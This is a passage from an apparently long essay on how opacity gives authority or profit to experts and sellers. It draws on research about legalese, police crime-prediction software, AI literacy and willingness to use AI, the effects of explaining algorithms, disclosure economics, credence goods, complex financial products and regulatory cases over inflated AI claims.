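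Ken Adams, who teaches contract drafting and favours much plainer contracts, raises other objections to the experiment in *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, published on Adams Drafting. One extract included the word "scienter", which Adams found in only 13 of the contracts filed with the American securities regulator over 60 days, while "negligence" appeared in 3,742, so lawyers may have disliked the extract because it was extreme even by their standards. Adams also thinks that the experiment could not separate the wish to protect fees from the wish to sound like a lawyer. He adds that group results hide the staunch traditionalists he has met, who in his experience keep writing new legalese that others copy.

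Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) next asked what people write when they have no template. For *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, they recruited 280 American adults online and counted how often the participants used centre-embedding, which means putting one clause in the middle of another, as in "a driver who, having drunk more than the law allows, hits a fence shall pay a fine". American federal laws contain several times as many of these clauses as newspapers, fiction or academic writing.

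In the first experiment, 200 people wrote laws against crimes such as arson and stories about people committing them. They used centre-embedding in 48.1 percent of the sentences in their laws, compared with 5.8 percent in their stories. In half of the tasks, they received some of the details only after finishing a draft. The revised laws were not clearly more convoluted than the others, which counts against the idea that laws become convoluted because drafters keep adding conditions.

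A story has different content from a law, so the other 80 people wrote either laws or explanations of laws for foreign tourists. The figures were 54.6 percent for the laws and 25.7 percent for the explanations. This gap of 29 percentage points was smaller than the 42-point gap in the first experiment, which suggests that some of the convolution comes from the subject matter.

Martínez and colleagues call their explanation the magic spell hypothesis. They propose that a law, like a spell, is meant to change the world by being uttered, and that people mark such language with unusual forms. In a pilot experiment, people asked to write a magic spell rhymed in 58.8 percent of their sentences, compared with 1.8 percent for people asked to describe a magical event. In *Is legal jargon actually a 'magic spell'?*, Mollica (2024) concludes that if convoluted sentences only signal that a text is law,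 drafters could choose a different signal that doesn't make the text harder to read.

The laypeople wrote legalese without having clients, so producing it doesn't require a financial motive, though lawyers may still have one for keeping it. The experiment was a narrow test of copying, because participants revised their own short drafts once, whereas lawyers inherit whole contracts from strangers. Copying remains a good explanation of why contracts stay convoluted, and the ritual sound of law may explain why people expect legal texts to read that way. None of these experiments measured whether readers respect or obey a law more when they struggle to follow it. Gibson guesses in MIT News' *MIT study explains why laws are written in an incomprehensible style* that the style was an accident of how people wrote the earliest laws. If so, the legal profession has kept up an opaque way of writing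 that most of its members may not like.

### Interpreting software that nobody can explain

Some employees of the Dutch police gained standing by explaining crime predictions that they, unlike a lawyer explaining a contract, did not understand. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) describes what happened over 31 months. The police had built software that predicted where and when burglaries and similar crimes were most likely. It divided the country into small squares and used 47 variables, including average house prices and the time since the last burglary. A group of intelligence officers, previously low-status staff who searched databases in a back office, had to pass the predictions on to police managers.

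At first the officers copied every prediction into a long list, and the managers took little interest. The officers then asked the data scientists who had made the software why it marked one square and not another. The data scientists gave them a list of the variables but didn't say which ones had mattered. So the officers looked for reasons in police records and asked patrol officers about the neighbourhoods. They deleted predictions that made no sense to them and added likely causes or suspects to others. The managers liked this much better and gave them about 20 minutes at the start of management meetings.

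The officers eventually relied on their own judgment and a simpler tool they had built in Excel. They presented their advice on a single slide without saying where it came from. The managers usually followed it and never noticed that the officers had stopped using the software's predictions.

This evidence comes from one police station, and opacity was only part of the reason for the officers' rise, since they had also become better at their job. Burglaries there had fallen by 47 percent in a year, which pleased the managers but may have had other causes. The data scientists believed that the software's calculations probably went beyond human reasoning, but it used logistic regression, a standard method in which a statistician can usually see how much each variable contributes. The data scientists could perhaps have given better answers, and the officers might then have had less reason to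 abandon the predictions. Instead, the authority that opacity created went to the interpreters, at the expense of the people who had built the system.

Other experts accept their software's output. For *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide*, Anthony (2021) spent two years observing four groups in an investment bank and found that they followed two distinct paths when they checked their financial analyses. Anthony calls trusting a tool without understanding how it works "black boxing." Anthony's earlier dissertation, *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work* (2018), observed that such tools increasingly contain assumptions that workers used to make themselves. A banker who once had to defend an assumption about growth may now leave it to the software. The client still sees the banker's name on the report, so the maker of the tool gains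 influence over the result but no visible authority.

### What a developer lacks

Each of these experts drew authority from something besides obscurity. British actuaries already had the standing to refuse, courts enforce a contract however it is written, and police managers listened to the intelligence officers because they could act on the advice. In Jamous and Peloille's account, knowledge that others cannot check mostly protects a position experts already hold.

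Professions also attach safeguards to this knowledge. A textbook published by eCampusOntario lists licensing laws, long training, and associations that are independent of the state and capital. In *The Professions as Knowledge Exchange Systems*, Boyce argues that the ethical principles and public legitimacy of professional bodies enable exchanges of knowledge that an ordinary market would handle less well. A patient who cannot judge a diagnosis can ask another doctor who learned the same medicine. Doctors share what they know with one another, and their profession once campaigned against remedies with secret recipes.

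An AI developer is a company that answers to its owners. Its engineers need no licence to train a model, and no professional body can bar them from practising for misleading a customer. Second opinions are also harder to get, because outside engineers have only limited access to the model.

People credit a surgeon's indetermination to the surgeon's own skill, but when a developer can't explain its model's answers, the unexplained part isn't anyone's professional judgment. A language model can also take over work for which nobody has written down the rules, which Jamous and Peloille thought would stay with the profession. If that happens, the indetermination passes from many licensed people to a product that one company owns. But that product is easier to test than a surgeon. A hospital can put the same thousand questions to two chatbots in an afternoon and compare their answers with its own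 doctors' answers, even if nobody can explain how either chatbot works.

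## Whether people trust and want AI more when they do not understand it

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies that found, with one important exception, that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it. Most people expect the opposite. In an online survey of 301 people, 64 percent predicted that those who know more about AI would want it more, while 17 percent predicted that they would want it less. All 36 executives surveyed at a large European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who know more about AI.

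### Knowing less and wanting AI more

Tully and colleagues define AI literacy as what a person actually knows about AI, as opposed to what they think they know. They wrote a test of 25 multiple-choice questions with advice from data scientists and programmers, and had Claude and ChatGPT draft a second test of 17 questions from a published list of skills. Some questions are about what training data is for or whether an algorithm can be biased, but others are about a security standard for payment cards or where a cloud service keeps its data. A person could therefore do well without knowing how a chatbot works.

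In a comparison of 27 countries, people viewed AI products less favorably in countries with more AI talent. An index by Tortoise Media scored each country's talent from job titles, coursework and programming activity. In late 2021, the polling company Ipsos had asked adults whether, for example, AI products make their lives easier and have more benefits than drawbacks. If one country had twice the talent score of another, agreement was about 6 percentage points lower, or about 4 after adjusting for differences in income, education and life expectancy. This is weak evidence about individuals, because the index measures specialists and most poll respondents are not specialists. The poll also predates ChatGPT.

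Five of the other studies tested individuals' knowledge of AI and correlated their scores with a single measure of willingness to use it. In the table, a negative correlation means that people who knew less were more willing to use AI. The correlations were derived from the published test statistics.

| Participants | Measure of willingness | Correlation with AI literacy |
|---|---|---|
| 234 American students | Would use a chatbot for written assignments | −0.23 |
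| 401 online workers | Reported use of AI tools in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 1,006 US adults, a representative sample | Prefer AI to a human for five tasks | −0.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | General attitude to AI products | −0.07 |
| 1,099 online workers | Prefer AI to a human for 26 tasks | −0.19 |

The link is consistent in direction but varies a great deal in size. In the representative sample, people who answered ten more of the 25 questions correctly scored, on average, about one point lower on a seven-point scale from "definitely prefer the human" to "definitely prefer the AI algorithm". Literacy accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in that sample, but only 0.5 percent in the sample with the weakest link.

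Tully and colleagues attribute the link to a sense that AI is magical. Someone who thinks that judging a joke requires a sense of humour may be amazed that a machine can do it, while someone who knows how software finds patterns will be less amazed. Participants with lower test scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". In the representative sample, these ratings accounted for only about 10 to 30 percent of the link between literacy and willingness.

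The less knowledgeable participants were more willing to use AI even though they did not have a higher opinion of it. In the study of 1,000 people, they rated AI as less capable of tasks such as composing a song or driving a car, and were more afraid that it would turn against humans or make them obsolete. A smaller follow-up with 203 people found no clear difference in how capable they thought AI was, and another found that less knowledgeable people considered its use less ethical.

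The exception came in the last study, which varied the kind of task. Half of its 1,006 participants considered ten tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as inventing a dish that represents a culture or counselling the dying. The other half considered tasks in the same fields that don't seem to need those qualities, such as scaling up a recipe for a crowd or analysing medical test results. For the first set of tasks, preference for AI fell by 0.12 points on the seven-point scale with each additional correct answer on the 17-question test. For the second set, it rose by 0.08 points, so people who know more about AI are apparently keener to have it do analytical work.

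Careless answers could produce some of this pattern. Participants who click at random score badly on a test and also give ratings near the middle of every scale, on average. If attentive people prefer a human for counselling and an algorithm for test results, those who answer at random will seem unusually keen on AI for counselling and unusually reluctant to use it for test results. Tully and colleagues reduced this problem by screening most of their participants with attention checks, but some checks were as simple as asking for 12 minus 4 and would catch only the most careless. The country comparison doesn't have this weakness, though it has others.

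In *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It*, Tully, Longoni and Appel advise marketers to stress the "magic" of AI to people who know little about it, but caution that these customers may overestimate its abilities. The direct evidence for this advice is weak. In a supplementary experiment, Tully and colleagues asked 1,032 US adults how likely they would be to have AI write a song for a friend's birthday. Half read a description of AI-generated music as enchanting and magical, and half read one that called it practical and efficient. The groups' average answers differed by 0.02 points on a seven-point scale, and the magical description had no clearly larger effect on people who knew less about AI.

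One paragraph of advertising is a small intervention, but this was the only study in the set that tried to change how magical AI seemed. The researchers also did not teach anyone about AI, so they could not establish whether learning about it puts people off. People who know little about AI may differ from others in ways that no test of AI literacy would measure.

### Explaining identical forecasts

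*The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that changed what people understood about an algorithm. The researchers recruited 509 people on Mechanical Turk to forecast demand for ten products. For each product, participants saw a chart of demand in the last ten periods and forecast demand for the next one. They then saw the algorithm's forecast and could revise their own. They earned a bonus of up to ten cents per product, with more accurate final forecasts earning more.

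The researchers measured reliance on the algorithm as the share of the distance towards its forecast that a participant moved:

weight on advice = (initial forecast − final forecast) ÷ (initial forecast − algorithm's forecast)

If someone first forecasts 900 units, sees that the algorithm forecasts 1,000, and settles on 940, the weight is (900 − 940) ÷ (900 − 1,000) = 0.4, or 40 percent. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the algorithm and 100 percent for someone who adopts its forecast.

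All participants saw the same forecasts from the algorithm, but three groups learned different things about their source. The first group learned only that an algorithm had produced them. The second read that the algorithm averaged the last ten periods. The third read an explanation of a neural network trained on 100,000 similar demand histories, including the calculations behind a forecast. Both explanations were true, because the researchers had chosen data for which the two methods gave the same results.

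| What participants learned about the method | Weight on advice | Felt they understood it (1 to 7) | Average error of final forecast (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.3% | 3.65 | 111 |
| It takes an average | 36.5% | 6.36 | 135 |
| It is a neural network | 55.6% | 4.64 | 107 |

Explaining the average made people rely on it less and made their forecasts less accurate. The algorithm's own error was only 66 units, so everyone would have done better to follow it more closely. Explaining the neural network made people rely on it slightly more, a difference that chance would produce about 2 times in 100, but had no clear effect on their accuracy.

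An average is the best possible forecast for data that fluctuate around a constant level, so explaining the method did not expose a defect. A company selling these forecasts would still have lost influence over its customers by explaining them. But participants had no information about either method's accuracy, and many probably took "it's just an average" as a sign of poor quality. A published record of accurate forecasts might have reassured them.

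People may also misjudge how an explanation will affect them. Before the main experiment, the team asked 450 students about algorithms that advise managers, and 95 percent wanted to know how such an algorithm worked. In the same class, students chose spare parts for a repair job with help from an algorithm whose rule was simple but optimal for the task. Those who received no explanation followed its advice 77 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for those who received one. *Keep It Mystic?* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2020) likewise found that explaining a simple forecasting algorithm improved understanding but made people value its advice less.

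Participants who had read an explanation in the main experiment also rated whether the method was too simple or too complex for the task. Each step towards "too simple" was associated with about 15 percentage points less weight on the advice, while rating the method too complex made no clear difference. The published version of the research, *The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022), calls this a plateau curve, in which reliance rises with complexity until the method seems adequate and then levels off. Armstrong had proposed a similar threshold for academic prose.

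The published version adds an experiment in which the researchers told participants beforehand that demand fluctuated around a constant level. An average is an obvious choice for such data, and explaining the method no longer clearly reduced its use. The harm therefore came from a mismatch between the method and what people thought the task required. A seller could correct this by explaining the task as well as the product. One weakness of the plateau curve is that people rated the method's complexity after making their final forecasts. Some who had ignored the advice may have justified doing so by calling the method too simple.

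### When an explanation repairs trust

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 people on an online course who graded one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh and lenient graders. Some learners saw only their final grade, some also read how the adjustment worked, and others saw both plus the original grades and the changes to them. They then rated the fairness and accuracy of the grading, among other things, and Kizilcec combined their answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

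Among learners whose grade was clearly lower than the one they had given themselves, trust averaged 3.02 with no explanation, 3.72 with an explanation of the procedure, and 2.77 when they also saw the original grades. With no explanation, trust was higher among learners who got roughly the grade they expected (4.18), but the two groups were almost level when the procedure was explained. The amount of information made no reliable difference to trust in this second group.

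So opacity can reduce trust among the customers a company has disappointed, who are also the most likely to complain. The groups were small, averaging 17 people for each combination of grade and explanation. The trust score also included a question about how well learners understood the grading. Those who saw everything felt they understood less than those who read only about the procedure, so part of the fall in "trust" may have reflected confusion.

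Explanations may also lower people's opinion of a system that has met their expectations. In 2018 Springer and Whittaker tested an algorithm that guessed people's moods from short texts they wrote about an emotional experience. According to Haubitz and colleagues, greater transparency made the algorithm seem less accurate, even when its guess matched what people expected. One possible reason is that people who see how a system reached a good answer also see its doubtful steps. Haubitz and colleagues cite Kizilcec's paper and a 2019 paper by Springer and Whittaker for the view that an explanation's effect depends on what people expected.

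Other experiments had the opposite result. Wang and Benbasat found in 2007 that people trusted the competence of an online shopping adviser more when it explained its recommendations. In *The effects of disclosing an algorithm’s inner workings and analytic thinking* (Pinzger, 2025), people weighed a product manager's sales forecast against one from a data scientist who used an algorithm. Describing how the algorithm worked made them rely on it more, but past a certain threshold, further detail did not help.

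This result differs from the one with the average, perhaps because participants were making different comparisons. Haubitz and colleagues had participants weigh an algorithm's forecast against their own, and anyone who learns that the algorithm only takes an average may think they can do as well by eye. Pinzger's participants chose between two outside advisers, and a description of careful work may have made the data scientist seem more credible. Pinzger found that people relied more on the algorithm when they considered its source credible.

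None of these experiments explained a language model to one group and withheld the explanation from another. A developer has some choice in how complicated to make a model sound. "It predicts the next word" is true of much of the training, but customers may think that method too simple for giving legal advice. "It has billions of adjustable numbers" is just as true and sounds more than complex enough. The plateau curve implies, though this still needs to be tested with chatbots, that the first description should put people off and the second should not, even though customers can't judge from either one whether the advice is good.

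### Magic and superhuman accuracy

In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) describe a way of talking about deep learning that presents it as magical and beyond present science, yet able to detect the truth about people with unprecedented accuracy. Deep learning uses many-layered neural networks and is also the basis of today's chatbots. They argue that seeming both mysterious and accurate gives these systems authority and shields their makers from blame. A person who receives a bad decision has little basis for contesting it if nobody can explain how the system works but everybody believes it is right.

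The theory starts from the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that modern people had stopped believing in mysterious forces because they believed they could, in principle, master everything by calculation. Deep learning is calculation, but even specialists can't fully explain why it works so well. Campolo and Crawford give examples of researchers who use the language of magic to describe it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told an interviewer that "it's still a kind of magic", and Ali Rahimi of Google compared the field to alchemy. Rahimi meant this as criticism, and Russell was admitting a gap in theory, so neither was advertising a product. Campolo and Crawford argue that this language matters because it spreads among experts, critics and the public, and that marketing is only part of it.

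Thomasen and Kellen (2025) take up the critique in *Smoke & Mirrors*. They describe claims to magic as a strategic way of avoiding legal or moral responsibility, which implies that the claims are intended to have this effect as well as having it.

The experiments support some parts of this theory better than others. People who find AI magical are more willing to use it, but describing it to people as magical did not make them more willing. Enchanted determinism also requires people to believe the system is accurate, and the less knowledgeable people in the studies by Tully and colleagues did not think AI was more capable than others did. They seem to have found AI magical without being confident in its accuracy. That may be enough to make someone try a chatbot for a poem, but it seems a poor basis for accepting an AI system's decision about a loan or a prison sentence.

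In the forecasting experiment, people gave some authority to technical sophistication, but not because it was mysterious. They relied most on the neural network after reading how it worked, and those who had read the explanation felt they understood the network better than those who had read nothing. Their ratings of their own understanding were still well below those of the group who had read about the average. A partly understood explanation may therefore be more persuasive than no explanation, which fits the finding that adding a meaningless equation to a research summary raised its ratings.

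These experiments did not measure whether opacity protects AI developers from blame. Kizilcec's results suggest that any such protection is limited, because learners who got a disappointing grade without an explanation trusted the system less than satisfied learners did. But without an explanation, even an angry learner may have no grounds for an appeal, and that would be enough to protect the grader.

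A fair test of enchanted determinism would vary claims of accuracy and explanations of the system separately. Researchers would tell some people that a system is highly accurate and tell others nothing about its record, then explain how it works to half of each group. The theory predicts that the accuracy claim should influence people most when they don't know how the system works. If people accept the claim just as readily after an explanation, accuracy alone is responsible for the system's authority.

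### Who might pay for mystery

Consumers who know little about AI are probably the easiest to impress, and AI attracts them most when it does something they thought only a person could do, such as writing a birthday song. For tasks like predicting which clients will leave a business, people who knew more about AI were more willing to use it. A company that sells software for such predictions therefore has less to gain from opacity, unless its method is so simple that customers would think less of it once they understood it.

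These findings concern willingness to use AI rather than to pay for it. Tully and colleagues told the students that the chatbot would be free, and most of their other participants only stated attitudes or preferences. The forecasters in the experiment by Haubitz and colleagues could lose a few cents by ignoring good advice, but they didn't have to buy the advice. Reported use in the study of 401 online workers is closer to real behaviour, but several of the tools covered, such as ChatGPT and Canva, have free versions.

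People who are less able or willing to pay may still be eager to use a free product. Income does not seem to be the obstacle, since it was unrelated to AI literacy among those 401 workers. But people who doubt that AI is capable and are somewhat afraid of it may be reluctant to subscribe, even if they are in awe of it. A student might gladly have a free chatbot write a love poem but refuse to spend ten dollars on it, while a hospital might pay a great deal for software that reads test results, even if nobody finds it amazing.

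## How sellers profit when buyers cannot judge quality

A hospital buying software to read test results has to agree on a price before it knows how good the software is, and the vendor usually knows more. A well-known argument in economics holds that a vendor with a poor product should not be able to charge as much as everyone else by keeping quiet about its quality, because buyers will assume the worst.

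### Why silence should give a bad seller away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and buyers can't see inside. The seller knows the number and can be vague about it, but can't lie. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same logic, buyers should conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number. Grossman showed that this holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, and who has the most to gain from misleading people.

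Paul Milgrom published a version of the argument in the same year. As CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains, the firm with the best news discloses it first. Buyers then know that a silent firm does not have the best news, so the firm with the second-best news has a reason to disclose too, then the third-best, and so on, in a process called unravelling.

Suppose the quality of chatbots is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay one dollar for each point of quality they expect. If no seller discloses quality, buyers expect 50 and pay $50. Sellers above 50 can earn more by disclosing, so they do. The sellers who remain silent now average 25, so those above 25 have a reason to disclose too. The price of a silent seller's chatbot halves with each round, until every seller above 0 has disclosed.

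Grossman's result assumes that sellers cannot lie, that disclosing and checking are free, that buyers know the seller knows the quality, and that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. These are strong assumptions, and several may not hold for an AI developer. For example, a developer may not have tested how often its chatbot invents sources, so a buyer who hears nothing about this can't tell whether the developer is withholding a bad result or never ran the test.

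### Costly disclosure and credulous buyers

If disclosure costs money, some sellers will earn more by staying silent. Suppose it costs $20. A seller of quality 39 would be left with $19 after disclosing, but would earn $20 by staying silent if buyers expect chatbots of undisclosed quality to average 20. That expectation is correct when every seller below 40 stays silent. In general, if disclosure costs *c*, sellers below 2*c* stay silent.

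Some buyers may also fail to draw the right conclusion. Let a share *s* of them take silence to mean average quality, 50, and let the price be an average of what the two groups would pay. The seller at the cut-off *k* earns the same either way:

k − c = (1 − s) × k/2 + s × 50

If *c* = 20, this gives k = (40 + 100s)/(1 + s), which is 60 when half the buyers are credulous. The table shows what happens with and without each obstacle.

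| Cost of disclosure | Credulous buyers | Who stays silent | Price of a silent chatbot | Average quality of silent chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | none | nobody | – | – |
| $20 | none | sellers below 40 | $20 | 20 |
| $0 | half | sellers below 33 | $33 | 17 |
| $20 | half | sellers below 60 | $40 | 30 |

The last two columns show who profits. When the cost of proving quality is the only obstacle, buyers pay $20 for silent sellers' chatbots, which are worth $20 on average. The worst sellers gain at the expense of slightly better sellers who can't afford to prove their quality. When proof is costly and half the buyers are credulous, silent sellers as a group charge $10 more than their products are worth. Costs can therefore explain why sellers keep quiet, but in this example silent sellers as a group earn more than their products are worth only if some buyers misread the silence.

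In a model that Robert Verrecchia published in 1983, disclosing information harms a firm because others can use it. *Discretionary Disclosure*, a set of slides on the model (Zhu, 2015), lists competitors, shareholders and employees among those who might do so. The greater the harm, the better the news has to be before the firm releases it. When a firm withholds a figure, traders therefore don't know whether the news is bad or just not good enough to justify the harm.

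For a developer, the $20 might stand for sales lost to a rival who copied a training method from a published report. But rivals can learn little from an error rate about how to build a better model, so by this reasoning buyers should be more suspicious of a missing error rate than of a missing training recipe. Zhu also suggests that the harm from disclosure may shrink with time, which could explain why some firms publish late. A developer might similarly describe a method once its rivals have worked it out.

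Verrecchia found that firms disclose more when their information is more precise. Richardson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001) gives an intuitive reason, which is that withholding a precise figure damages a firm more than withholding an imprecise one. AI capability evaluations have become less reliable, and if buyers would discount a good result anyway, a developer loses less by not publishing it.

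*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment on how people interpret silence. One player, the sender, saw a secret number and could reveal or withhold it, but could not lie about it. The other player, the receiver, tried to guess the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, whereas unravelling predicts that they would reveal almost every number. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld.

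The amount of information senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were right on average. This is some evidence that people who benefit from opacity know it. But the senders were playing a simple game for small sums, while an AI company has many departments that may expect different things of its customers. The receivers also trusted too much in a setting without repeated feedback, so customers who find out each month what they have bought may not stay as trusting.

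### Products that buyers cannot judge even after using them

Some products have qualities that buyers can't judge even after use. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni named these credence qualities in 1973, and goods that depend on them became known as credence goods. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels better but doesn't know whether the appendix was diseased.

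The same chatbot can be an ordinary product for an advertising agency that wants slogans and a credence good for a customer who wants a summary of a 400-page contract. That customer wants the summary to avoid reading the contract, but would have to read it to know whether the summary left out something important.

Sellers of credence goods have an incentive to oversell when they also decide how much the buyer needs. A mechanic who diagnoses a fault and then charges for the repair can recommend more work than necessary. Some AI developers charge by the amount of text a model processes, including reasoning that the customer may not see in full, and the customer can't easily tell whether the model needed to reason for so long. Customers would therefore have trouble noticing if a developer overcharged, though this isn't evidence that any developer does.

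Grossman proposes warranties as a solution when quality is hard to verify but failure is easy to observe. Buyers can't inspect how well a car is built, for example, but they can tell when it breaks down. A seller can promise to pay for breakdowns, which would lose money for a seller of bad cars. In Grossman's model, customers who dislike risk should take anything less than a full warranty as a sign that the seller is trying to mislead them.

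Warranties are a less reliable sign of quality for chatbots. Grossman assumes that the probability of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality, but a chatbot's mistakes also depend on what the customer asks and how carefully anyone checks the answers. A developer with an excellent product might therefore still refuse to insure a careless customer. A warranty also pays only when someone notices the failure, and a person who reads a chatbot's summary of a contract may never notice an error in it.

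Sellers can also hide part of what a product costs. In 2006 Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson used the term "shrouded attributes" for features, such as the price of printer ink, that some buyers overlook when they choose a product. Competitors may have no reason to point out such charges. Suppose a hotel room costs $100 a night to provide, and half the guests forget about parking and minibar charges, which bring in $40 of profit from each of those guests. Competition pushes the price of the room down to $80. If a rival that charges $100 with no extras advertised the other hotels' charges, guests who learned about them could park down the street, bring their own drinks and book the $80 room. The rival would have paid for advertising that helped guests save money at other hotels.

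The hotels in this example don't earn more than usual, because competition leads them to offset the income from the charges with lower room rates. Guests who know about the charges benefit at the expense of those who don't. Hidden charges can therefore persist in a competitive market even when they don't raise sellers' profits.

The comparison with AI depends on whether an informed customer can avoid the hidden cost while keeping the same product. A company that learns its staff spend hours correcting a chatbot's mistakes has to keep correcting them or buy a more accurate chatbot. A developer with a more accurate product therefore gains by telling customers to count those hours, so the cost of mistakes is unlikely to stay hidden for long unless customers can't see the mistakes at all.

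### Complicated products in finance

Finance provides better evidence on prices than the AI market does, because researchers can calculate what a financial product was worth and compare that with what buyers paid. The products come with full written terms, but they are still opaque because it is hard to work out what the terms imply.

In 2007 the French bank Crédit Agricole sold households a product called Jayanne 4, which took in more than 2 billion euros. It credited 5 percent a year for the first three years, and after that only in years when none of four share indices was below its starting level. After eight years, buyers got their money back plus either the sum of those credits or the average of the half-yearly readings of the basket of indices, up to a cap, whichever was greater. They received 116 percent of what they had put in, a return of less than 2 percent a year.

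The example comes from *Catering to investors through product complexity* (Célérier and Vallée, 2016), which covers some 54,000 such products sold in 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010. Célérier and Vallée used a program to count the separate features in each payoff formula and found an average of 2.5. For 141 products tied to the same share index, they also estimated the mark-up, the difference between what the household paid and what it would cost the bank to cover its promise in the market.

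The average mark-up was 0.76 percent of the investment per year, on top of the fees that banks disclosed. Each additional feature was associated with a mark-up 0.34 percentage points higher, almost half the average. In a larger sample of about 5,300 products that had already paid out, each additional feature was associated with a yearly return about 0.4 percentage points lower.

Households may have been attracted by the products' high advertised returns rather than by their mystery. Banks advertised the return in the best possible case, which averaged 8.2 percent a year among products that paid a fixed coupon, at a time when the comparable market interest rate averaged 3.7 percent. More complicated products promised higher best-case returns. The complicated formulas may have served mainly to make these returns possible and to obscure how seldom they would be paid. Most product names did not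 suggest mystery either. Among products sold in France, 18 percent had names suggesting security, while 4 percent had names suggesting magic, such as Elixir.

Célérier and Vallée first described their results as consistent with banks using complexity strategically. In the published version, *Catering to Investors Through Security Design* (Célérier and Vallée, 2017), they call complexity a by-product of catering to investors who want high returns. The second description fits the evidence better because they observed prices and formulas but not the banks' intentions.

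It is also unclear whether banks aimed complex products at the least sophisticated buyers. Savings banks, whose customers were mainly rural people with low or middle incomes, sold products with 0.24 more features than those of ordinary commercial banks, but private banks, which serve the wealthy, sold products with 0.20 more. The mark-up figures come from only two months, one of them in the aftermath of the financial crisis, and part of the mark-up may have covered the cost of designing the more complex products.

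Professional investors did no better with complicated mortgage securities. A bank makes these by pooling home loans and dividing the repayments among several classes of security, paying the safest class first. In *Complexity in Structured Finance*, a draft of a paper published in 2019, Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2016) measured the complexity of American deals made from 1999 to 2007. Their index combined the number of loan groups, the number of securities and three page counts from the prospectus. The most complicated deal had 68 securities, 10 loan groups and 391 pages of prospectus.

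In the draft, an increase of one standard deviation in complexity, roughly the gap between a typical deal and a fairly complicated one, raised the default rate of top-rated (AAA) securities by 6.2 percentage points, from an average of 37 percent. That is a relative increase of 17 percent, or 18 percent in the final version, *Complexity in Structured Finance* (Ghent, Torous and Valkanov, 2019). The researchers conclude in the draft that "it literally pays issuers to be complex," because the more complicated securities did not yield more, although investors should have demanded a higher yield to compensate for the risk.

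A more innocent explanation is that banks need more elaborate structures to make safe securities out of poor loans. *Complexity and Loan Performance* (Furfine, 2014) found that loans in more complicated commercial mortgage deals performed worse, and that prices did not reflect this. Ghent and colleagues point out that poor loans would end up in complicated deals on the innocent explanation too. Their own evidence is stronger because the link between complexity and default remained about as large after they accounted for the performance of the underlying loans. Issuers usually owned the lowest class of security, and Ghent and colleagues suggest that complicated rules let cash flow to the lower classes while the loans were doing well, leaving less for the AAA investors later.

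All of these defaults, however, followed one collapse in house prices that few people, including executives in the business, expected. Investors who thought prices would not fall had little reason to read 391 pages about what would happen if they did. Complexity may have cost them money only because they, too, were wrong about house prices. The prospectuses disclosed the structure, and the buyers were large institutions that could have paid someone to analyse it, yet they still lost money. A system card of several hundred pages could fail buyers of AI in the same way.

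### When ignorance serves the customer

Opacity can also benefit buyers. Dang, Gorton and colleagues (2017) argue in *Banks as Secret Keepers* that bank deposits work as money because nobody can look closely at the loans behind them. Suppose a claim on a bank's loans is equally likely to turn out to be worth $120 or $80. If nobody can tell which, everyone accepts it at $100, and its owner can use it to pay a $100 bill. If experts can find out early, half of the time they will pay only $80 for it, and the owner can't pay the bill. The claim is worth $100 on average in both cases, but the owner needs the full $100 on the day the bill is due.

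In this model, the bank provides secrecy as a service. When its loans are risky enough to make investigation worthwhile, the bank has to issue less money or lend less to keep experts from investigating them. Firms with very risky or very transparent projects find it cheaper to raise money in the stock market, where investors do investigate and prices move.

Dang and colleagues assume that these banks don't know how to interpret the details they hide, so they have no advantage over their depositors and nothing to gain by revealing those details selectively. An AI developer that can't explain its model is in a somewhat similar position, because it shares its customers' ignorance.

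But the benefit depends on what people would do with the information. The loans in the model have already been made, so an expert who learns early that one will fail can't improve it and can only avoid sharing the loss. But a hospital that learns its software misses a certain disease can stop using it for that disease. Customers use AI products rather than pass them on at face value, so they usually gain from knowing more. The argument might apply to some investors who need to sell shares in an AI company on a particular day, but no one promises that shares will hold their value.

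### AI labels and untested accuracy

Start-up investors have often been willing to pay for the "AI" label itself. In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed 2,830 European start-ups classified as AI companies, and in about 40 percent of them it found no evidence that AI mattered to the product. It also reported that start-ups with the label raised 15 to 50 percent more per funding round than other technology companies.

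Outside data services had applied many of the labels, and the companies hadn't corrected them, although this is often told as a story of start-ups fooling investors. Real AI companies may also have raised more because they needed expensive engineers or had better prospects. Measuring what the label was worth would require comparing start-ups that carried it without using AI with similar start-ups that didn't carry it. The label is probably worth less now that almost any software company can add a language model to its product in a few weeks.

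American regulators have accused some companies of making specific false claims. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission a total of $400,000 over misleading statements about their use of AI. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The commission said tests on general text had found it to be 53 percent accurate.

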